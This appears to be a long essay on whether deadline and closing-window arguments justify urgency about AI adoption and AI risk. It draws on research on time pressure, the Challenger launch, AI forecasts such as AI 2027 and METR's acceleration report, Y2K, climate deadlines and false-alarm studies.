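An invented example shows how much a head start shrinks when knowledge goes out of date. Suppose two colleagues practise equally hard, but one starts a year before the other, and half of what they know about AI tools becomes useless every six months. After the late starter's first year, the early starter knows 25% more. A year later, the gap is 5%. If nothing they learned went out of date, the gap would be 100% after the first year and 50% after the second.

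Piper's claim seems right about tricks for wording requests to one model, which may be useless a few months later. It seems too strong about checking AI-written contracts for mistakes, because a lawyer who has learned to do that can probably use the skill with the next model too.

Data is another possible advantage. A company that records which customer complaints it resolved, and how, can use those records to instruct or test an AI system. A competitor that kept no records can't recreate them later. But a company can start keeping such records today without buying any AI, so this is a good, reversible first step.

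The NANDA report's warning rests on switching costs, which give vendors a real reason to hurry. Once a customer has trained its staff on one system and connected it to everything else, rival vendors may have lost their chance to make a sale. High switching costs also make the purchase harder to reverse, which gives the customer a reason to be careful. A company that hasn't chosen can still pick any product, including ones that don't exist yet.

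Suppose a vendor charges $100,000 a year and offers 20% off a three-year contract if the customer signs by Friday. The contract would cost $240,000. A customer who paid yearly could leave after the first year, having spent $100,000, or stay for all three and spend $300,000. If the chance of wanting to leave after a year is above 30%, paying yearly is cheaper on average. The best AI models change every few months, so many customers should probably put the chance higher than that.

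Competition could impose a firmer deadline. If a rival uses AI to cut its prices and wins customers who never come back, a late adopter may have no customers left. The risk depends on the business. A translation agency whose competitors halve their prices may have only months to respond, while a hairdresser can wait years to see which booking system works best. Gartner's window of three to six months is more plausible for software companies, whose customers might well switch quickly to a product with better AI, than for the other large companies to which Workpath applied it.

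### What early adopters have gained

If companies without AI were rapidly losing their chance, companies with it should be pulling ahead. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. In McKinsey's survey, published in August, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share hadn't grown.

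So most businesses that haven't adopted AI have many peers that haven't either, and many adopters have seen little benefit so far. But these figures don't show how much the most successful adopters gained, and they reflect what companies did with earlier models. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so returns could improve quickly even if companies don't change how they use them.

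Research on older kinds of AI gives some support to starting early. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) used Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI reduced productivity and profits at first, as factories reorganised their work. Among factories that survived, those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. As with the early leaders in nappies, this comparison leaves out those that failed.

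When a loss comes before the gain, a company that waits can't expect the benefits as soon as it needs them, but it can still get them later. A factory that starts two years later may go through the same difficult period, only later, and it can learn from other factories' mistakes. Waiting does permanent harm only if competitors take its customers in the meantime.

The early rewards of using AI were small for office workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who used AI chatbots had gained no measurable advantage in earnings or hours. People who started in 2024 instead of 2023 therefore hadn't missed a pay rise by waiting, though this result may not last because today's tools are much more capable.

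A worker may still have to hurry if the boss believes in the deadline. Shumer can only predict what will happen to people who ignore AI, but VandeHei can make his prediction come true, at least for people who work at Axios.

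## What urgency does to the people deciding

People who hear that time to act is running out may decide badly because they have too little time to think, or because they feel hurried even though they have enough. A student with five minutes left in an exam is short of time and feels hurried. A minister who hears that an intelligence explosion is two years away has time to commission research and hear objections, but may feel too hurried to do either.

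### Less time to think

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Heitz's review *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (2014) traces this finding through more than a century of experiments. A common explanation is that people gather evidence until they have enough to choose, and settle for less when they are in a hurry. *Think fast! The implications of emphasizing urgency in decision-making* fitted two mathematical versions of this idea to six earlier datasets. Both indicated that people told to hurry need less evidence, but the two versions differed on what else changes.

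*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) asked 1,635 online workers whether news headlines were accurate, a task closer to judging a warning about AI. They first had to answer within seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and could then reconsider for as long as they liked. After reconsidering, they believed the false headlines less and the true ones about as much as before. Thinking longer didn't make them more partisan, contrary to some psychologists' predictions.

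The dots also took up attention, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from lack of time. But *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability* (Sultan et al., 2022) also found that people in a hurry were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

If closing-window arguments work the same way, an advocate loses little by giving people a day to think about a good argument, but may lose a lot if the argument is bad. However, people can reject many false headlines from general knowledge, whereas no one can work out whether AI research needs ever larger experiments just by thinking about it for a day.

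The evidence is less clear on whether hurried people take more risks. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found that time pressure made people more cautious when they stood to lose money. Kirchler and colleagues found the opposite in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), using experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries. People who had to answer within 7 seconds gambled more to avoid losses than people who had to wait before answering. They also gambled less for gains, though this result was less clear. If the larger study is right, a speaker who describes a threatened loss and demands a quick answer makes listeners more willing to gamble.

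Other researchers have failed to replicate two well-known claims about haste and morality. One is Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 finding that people who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more money to a shared pot. As the Association for Psychological Science explains, their analysis left out the many participants who answered too slowly. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with about 3,600 people and counted everyone, time pressure made practically no difference. The effect reappeared when they left out those who missed the time limit. Generous people may answer faster, in which case removing slow answers makes the hurried group look more generous than it was.

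The other claim, that time pressure makes people cheat, rested on two experiments with 72 people each. *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated one of them with 428 people and one important change to the procedure, and found no increase in cheating.

### Believing that time is short

ALQahtani and colleagues (2016), in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, gave 42 medical residents in Saudi Arabia eight written cases to diagnose. After each case, the researchers told some residents that they were behind schedule and the rest that they were ahead. Those told they were behind spent 96 seconds on each case, compared with 152 for the others, and made 37% more mistakes.

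But *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (Norman et al., 2014) found that, among about 200 residents, those told to work quickly were just as accurate as those told to be thorough. The quick ones spent only about 20 seconds less on each case, compared with almost a minute less in the first study, so they may have given up time they didn't need.

Feeling hurried can also change which task people choose. In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), Zhu, Yang and Hsee offered 124 people either three or five chocolates for writing short reviews. When both offers stayed open for a day, 13% took the three chocolates. When the smaller offer expired in 10 minutes, 31% took it, even though they had plenty of time to earn five.

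Medical Xpress (2018) describes such choices as impractical, but they may come from a sensible habit. Someone with two errands should go first to the shop that closes in 10 minutes, because the other will still be open afterwards. The habit goes wrong when there is time for only one errand. The paper's other experiments gave similar results, but no independent team seems to have repeated them.

According to a broader theory, a shortage of anything, including time, takes over people's attention. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir gave people either a few seconds or many for each round of a quiz game. Players with few seconds made better use of each one. But when they could borrow seconds from later rounds at high interest, they borrowed too much and scored lower.

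Shah and colleagues also reported that scarcity tires the mind. A team that repeated 21 prominent social science experiments in 2018 couldn't reproduce that result, but Shah and colleagues found the overborrowing again when they repeated their own studies. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 experiments from across scarcity research, with some clear successes and some failures. It is therefore reasonable to think that people who feel short of time may borrow too much from their own future, but there is much weaker support for the claim that scarcity tires the mind.

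### When a deadline cures delay

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime, and they often don't. Tversky and Shafir, in *Choice under Conflict* (1992), offered students $5 to complete a long questionnaire. The return rate was 60% when they had five days, 42% when they had three weeks and 25% when they had no deadline (reported in Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, 2021).

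Tversky and Shafir also argued that people delay when a choice is difficult. They asked people to imagine a one-day sale on a Sony CD player, and about a third said they would wait before buying anything. When the shop also had a bargain on a better but more expensive Aiwa, almost half said they would wait. But 40 later replications, with 26,703 participants, cast doubt on this effect.

A deadline might still help someone who is stuck. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure made people less likely to put off a choice between options with different attractions. It didn't have this effect when the options had different drawbacks, which is how many people see the choice between pausing AI and racing to build it.

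People put off pleasant things too. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), Shu and Gneezy gave people certificates for a café. More than 30% used one that expired within a few weeks, but fewer than 10% used one that lasted two months, according to Berman (2016). The gap was smaller for film tickets. The National (2018) reports that 49% of people used a voucher valid for two weeks and 35% used one valid for six weeks. People given more time had expected to be more likely to go.

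People sometimes fail to act because they forget. Knowles and colleagues describe an experiment by Taubinsky in which people who had signed up for a survey got either two days or 21 days to complete it. Without a reminder, 59% of those with the short deadline completed it, compared with 42% of those with the long one. With a reminder, the rates were about 74% and 73%, so the deadline hardly mattered.

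Knowles and colleagues wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders, offering to give $10 to charity for each person who answered a five-minute survey. Unlike Tversky and Shafir's students, people with no deadline responded most, and people with a month to reply responded least. Almost half of the replies came within three days. People given a month seem to have felt free to put the survey off, while those given no deadline may have read the letter as a request to do it now.

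Urgent wording doesn't always help, though. Knowles and colleagues cite a fundraising experiment by Karlan and colleagues in which adding "now is the time to give" didn't increase donations.

For many years, the best-known evidence that deadlines help was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one of its studies, 60 students had three weeks to correct three texts. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for those with only a final deadline.

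The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson had examined the original data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) and concluded that someone had severely tampered with it or made it up. Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 matched another student exactly in the number of errors corrected in each of the three texts. The reported effect of weekly deadlines on corrections was larger than the difference in height between men and women. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), they found that someone had altered 13 grades in the paper's other main study. Wertenbroch accepted the evidence and asked for the retraction. Ariely said the data couldn't be trusted and that he didn't know how this had happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

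Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, had already repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. Weekly deadlines had no detectable effect on errors found, lateness or pay. The sample was large enough to detect effects as big as the original ones, but could have missed a small benefit. Most participants who could set their own deadlines did so, which suggests people want deadlines whether or not they help.

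Deadlines can also harm long projects. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, who paid students $95 if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% succeeded when they also had to meet weekly targets. A student who falls ill in the second week can make up the hours later only if the rules allow it. A deadline therefore seems most useful for a short task that people already want to do, and less useful for a long one whose difficulties they can't foresee.

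### What urgency does to a group

Fear can make people consider fewer options even when they have no deadline. Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, gave 101 students multiple-choice problems with no time limit and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options.

A deadline can make a group less welcoming to a colleague who disagrees, even though that colleague may point out an option the others have missed. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts choosing where to hold a camp. When the decision was due soon, the scouts thought worse of a member who argued against the majority than they did when they still had time.

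Something similar may have happened on the evening of January 27, 1986, when NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning in unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. They had a few hours to assemble their evidence before presenting it to NASA by telephone, and they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

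The short preparation time probably weakened their case. Their evidence mainly covered flights with O-ring damage, and since some of those were in warm weather, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that later investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage, and found that all four flights below 66°F had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

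NASA's managers were unhappy with the advice. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His question left out the option of waiting a few hours or days for warmer weather.

Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued against launching until they saw they weren't persuading anyone. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Back on the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

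In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the widespread belief that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She found that engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, studied it and approved the next flight each time, until damage that should have alarmed them seemed normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance". The managers broke no NASA rules that night. NASA expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and by that standard the evidence about cold looked weak. NASA had already postponed this launch several times, so its managers were willing to wait when they accepted the reason.

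Vaughan's account makes it harder to blame one evening's pressure, but it still leaves a role for urgency. She thought years of pressure to keep the shuttle flying had shaped what people at NASA considered an acceptable risk. Another day might have helped only if someone had used it to plot all 24 flights on one chart.

### An emergency that lasts for years

The Challenger decision took one evening, but people who worry about AI may feel they are in an emergency for decades. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, had met people who put parts of their lives on hold because of AI. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she proposes two principles for how to live in the meantime.

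**The right response to an emergency depends on how long it will last.** People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favours from friends, but all of these leave them worse off later. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to stay up all night, but someone with a year should sleep.

**The right response to urgency depends on how well we know what to do.** Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. When nobody knows what will work, general abilities such as scientific knowledge, honesty and experience of running projects are more likely to be useful than extra hours on one plan, even if time is short.

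Salamon adds that an emergency can sometimes be a wake-up call that gets people to drop pointless obligations and do what they care about. To tell this apart from borrowing from the future, she suggests checking whether they have become more capable. They may have started exercising and trying new things, whereas people who are borrowing from the future have no time for exercise and rely on stimulants.

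In 2022, Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She wanted people to keep their hobbies and friendships and not give up on having children. This advice depended less on timing than on her view that people had a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. Her evidence is mostly personal. About five people had told her, unprompted, that they had lost their serious hobbies or interests because they worried about AI, and she suspected the same of about 20 more. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because others would then take over, but in 2022 she still thought her own work mattered.

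A commenter called Buck replied that a high rate of burnout might be worthwhile. Some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35, and work done now may be worth more than work done after many others have joined the field. Someone who works 60 hours a week for two years and then burns out has worked as many hours as someone who works 35 hours a week for about three years and five months. If the crucial period ends before then, and every hour is equally useful, the person who burned out will have contributed more.

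Salamon would agree if AI safety were a single engineering project lasting a year or two. But she thinks the field is still confused and needs people who notice when a project makes no sense, which exhausted people are less likely to do. She also expects a new researcher to be more productive two years later.

Rob Bensinger liked the post but objected to treating AI as separate from ordinary life, since parents who want their children to grow up already have a reason to care about AI. He also thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves. Ben Pace doubted that free time usually builds useful abilities, since people spend much of it watching videos and chatting. He blamed burnout on bad working conditions and broken promises of support. Salamon answered that she had heard people use the AI emergency as an excuse for leaving bad conditions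 in place.

Another commenter, Shmi, compared AI safety to a marathon of unknown length and wondered whether people played this down to keep up the sense of urgency. In a related passage that she had cut from her post, Salamon suggested that false emergencies spread partly because hurried people pass on a message before thinking about it. She pointed out that this doesn't show that any particular emergency is false.

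Some people now expect much less time than Salamon did. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that superintelligence could arrive within a year has a stronger reason to sprint under the first principle. How the second principle applies still depends on the job. An engineer who knows how to protect a company's models from theft can use extra hours well, but a researcher looking for a new theory of alignment may benefit more from sleep.

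### When haste helps and when it harms

Some people make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that quick judgements deserve trust when a situation follows regular patterns and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. An experienced fire commander often meets both conditions. No minister can have had that kind of practice with an intelligence explosion, because nobody has been through one.

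Urgency also helps people who have made a decision but keep putting off acting on it. If legislators agree that AI companies should report how much of their research they have automated, setting a date for the vote may get the law passed before they forget about it. If they later find a mistake in the law, they can amend it with little harm done.

The same date could do harm if they were voting on a permanent ban and didn't yet know how to detect violations. They would need time to gather evidence, and a junior official who knew about a flaw might not interrupt a hurried meeting. When a choice is that hard to undo, a group can protect itself by hearing objections well before the deadline and agreeing in advance what would make it stop. NASA and Thiokol could have settled how cold was too cold for the O-rings months earlier, when nobody was waiting to launch.

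## What happened to earlier deadlines

In 1983, Americans heard that they led the world in AI by two to three years and were about to lose that lead to Japan. Enough time has passed to check this warning. More recent ones are harder to judge, because their dates keep changing or because people disagree about why nothing happened.

### The Fifth Generation

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck named their book *The Fifth Generation* after a ten-year Japanese government project to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation. *The great race*, a 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, quotes their warning that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". At that rate, the lead would have been gone by 1986.

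In *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) thought Japan might have an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world" by the middle of the 1990s. They wrote that Americans could decide when to take part but not whether to, and urged them to start "at once". According to The Christian Science Monitor, the book listed several possible responses, including a joint venture with the Japanese, which would have ended the race. Feigenbaum and McCorduck strongly preferred a national laboratory. Feigenbaum had also helped found two companies that sold the kind of AI he wanted the country to invest in.

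Japan planned to spend about $450 million of public money and spent a little over $400 million. Other countries hurried to respond. The United States never built the national laboratory, but American computer companies formed a research consortium, and the Pentagon's research agency spent about $1 billion over ten years on a programme called Strategic Computing. Britain started a £350 million programme.

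The Japanese project ended in 1992 without the intelligent machines it had promised. Its researchers had built specialised computers for logical reasoning, but ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted the specialised ones. But the New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) reported that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science, and the *ICOT Evaluation Report* credits it with bringing company and university researchers together.

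The American response doesn't explain why Japan fell short of its own goals. Some of them, such as giving computers common sense, required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. Japan never gained the uncatchable lead that was supposed to close the window for other countries, so this was a false alarm.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that AI would become enormously important, but they were decades early. They were also wrong about the remedy. A national laboratory founded in 1983 would probably have concentrated on expert systems, programs that follow rules collected from human specialists. Companies lost interest in these within about ten years. Today's leading models learn from data instead, so a country that had won the race would have led in the wrong technology.

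### Following one forecast through its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story about a fictional company whose AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, has revised its forecasts several times since.

The revisions are easy to misread because they concern different milestones:

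- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can do all of a company's AI research, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at practically every mental task. The group also calls this AGI.

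The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but many readers took the title to mean that they expected it that year. The most likely year isn't the same as the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

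AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have given for AGI over the years:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
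| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At the end of 2022, Kokotajlo thought AGI was four or five years away, and three years later he thought it was five years away. His forecasts alone might suggest that the date will always recede. But Lifland's median moved 25 years closer in about five years, so the same period could equally suggest that forecasters had been too slow to see AGI coming.

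Some newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. He had, but they exaggerated the change by comparing the year he previously considered most likely with the median of his new forecast.

The delay came more from forecasters revising their assumptions than from slow progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group said that changes in its modeling assumptions had moved its forecasts more than new evidence had.

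In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 were on schedule, but that the things they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the story places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65% combines very different measurements. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. On a test of fixing software bugs, the best model scored 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The effect of AI on the speed of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was behind schedule. A company can sell a lot of AI without speeding up research, so the average is only a rough guide to how close an explosion is.

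By April, the forecasts were getting shorter again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI was completing longer programming tasks than they had expected. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by a new Anthropic model that he now thought an Automated Coder would only need to complete tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

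In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The three now thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Lifland was still very uncertain, giving a 10% chance of an Automated Coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

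Then, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the group's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than an Automated Coder, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

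### What changed in November 2026

The main reason was a report on Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the story in *AI 2027* doesn't reach until five months later.

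The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

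The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days after METR's report. The project said it wanted to release the forecast "quickly given the urgency of the topic" and that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. In July 2025, corrections to errors in an earlier model were one reason Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

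A surprising measurement may also be wrong. In August, the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Suppose 4% was right, and that an investigation like METR's would find such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report should then raise the chance to 25%. The forecasters raised it further because they concluded that their model had been wrong and no longer trusted the 4%. They may well be right, but five days is a short time to work out why a model failed, and they said they had reached no strong conclusions about the cause.

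The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an article he wrote in eight hours, but changed his mind after more thought and new evidence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. AI that can do all AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields.

He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. METR found that the pace of progress had doubled, so a factor of about 1.6 would still be unexplained. The objection therefore weakens the case that AI contributed but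 doesn't eliminate it.

Another objection concerns how much AI speeds up each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which he finds hard to believe. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But they were comparing OpenAI's newest AI with an older model, so the speed-up compared with having no AI must be larger.

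Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports an even bigger gap between tests and ordinary work. Extrapolating from METR's tests suggests that the best models in September could reliably complete tasks that take a person almost 27 hours. Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data puts the figure for real work there at about 12 minutes. But people at work often give AI vague or impossible tasks, which makes it look less capable than it is. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. He wants Anthropic to publish that data, which would probably do more to settle the matter than another forecast.

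Some people who take the METR report seriously still expect less than the AI Futures Project does. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

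The AI Futures Project has an interest in being believed, since it wants AI companies to pause. But it has moved its dates in both directions, explained why and published the old ones, so they don't look like a salesman's false deadlines. The recent forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but someone deciding how to respond should remember that they moved a long way in three months and could move back.

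### When a deadline passes quietly

A deadline may pass without visible harm because the warning was false, because people acted in time, or because the harm has been done but nobody can see it yet. The year-2000 problem shows how hard it can be to choose between the first two explanations.

To save memory, early programmers often stored 1975 as 75. In 2000, their programs would treat 00 as 1900, and a bank's computer might calculate that a loan from 1999 had been running for minus 99 years. Nobody could postpone the date, and engineers could test for the problem by setting a computer's clock forward. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

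Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, but the few failures show that the Y2K bug was real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

The best evidence that people overreacted to Y2K is that Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary, because many organisations could have waited for a program to fail and then repaired it. But countries that prepared less also tended to rely less on computers, and they benefited from repairs that American software companies had already made.

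Both explanations are probably right for different computers. A bank had good reason to finish its repairs in 1999, because it might otherwise have lost track of millions of accounts, and that would have been hard to undo. A small shop faced the same deadline but could have waited to see whether its till printed the wrong date, because that mistake could have been corrected afterwards.

The March 2023 call for a pause in AI development differs because it set no date for a disaster. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter. They wanted companies to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause.

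No major company announced such a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. Six months was the proposed length of the pause, not a prediction of when AI would become dangerous. Critics could call the letter a false alarm because no catastrophe had happened six months later, but that doesn't show that the signatories were wrong about the danger.

It is harder to say what the world lost by ignoring the letter. People are still proposing pauses in late 2026, so the chance to pause didn't disappear in 2023. A pause may be more difficult now, because companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and more people depend on their products. Or a pause in 2023 might have come too early to achieve much. The letter included no measure that would help decide between these possibilities.

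Climate deadlines illustrate harm that arrives long after people cause it. In March 2009, Prince Charles said the world had 100 months to change its behaviour or risk catastrophic climate change. Nothing special happened when the 100 months ended in July 2017, but that didn't show the emissions had been harmless, because carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries.

A better-known deadline followed in 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported on how to limit warming to 1.5°C. In most scenarios that achieved this, emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe.

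The 12 years were a deadline for meeting a target. The IPCC later estimated that, from 2020, people could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, that would take 12.5 years. But each year's emissions add only about 0.02°C, whether or not warming has already passed the limit. If it passes 1.5°C, the world can still keep it below 1.6°C, unless warming sets off an abrupt and irreversible change such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and nobody knows exactly when that would happen.

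Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues criticised such deadlines in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). They feared that when the date came, people would decide either that it was too late to act or that scientists had raised a false alarm. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

Supporters of deadlines reasonably reply that voters can check whether a government met a 2030 emissions target, but can't easily hold it to a promise to reduce emissions "as soon as possible". This is a good argument for setting dates for what governments will do, but it doesn't justify telling people that the chance to help will end on the same date.

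A warning about AI could be even harder to judge afterwards. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 only if nobody slows development. If governments slow it and none arrives, the forecasters and their critics can disagree about whether the warning worked or it was never going to happen. The best evidence would then be measurements made before the slowdown, such as how quickly AI was speeding up research.

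### What false alarms cost

People who predict disasters by a certain date often hear that they will lose the public's trust if they are wrong, and Bostrom counts this among the risks of campaigning for a pause. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust, because forecasters issue thousands of them and soon find out whether they were right. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

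*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examines tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, after adjusting for other differences such as tornado strength.

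Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. Forecasters who warn earlier, on weaker evidence, therefore give people more time to shelter, but may lose about as many lives as they save because false alarms make people less willing to shelter.

The study didn't observe how people responded to warnings, so it doesn't show whether they stopped listening after too many false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no relation between the false-alarm rate people perceived and the actual rate in their county. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. If residents don't know their local false-alarm rate, it is hard to see how it could make them ignore warnings, so places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some other reason.

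LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Treating the roads cost money, but leaving them untreated on a freezing night cost much more. People followed the advice less when false alarms were very common, but lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. When participants were told the probability of freezing, they made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice.

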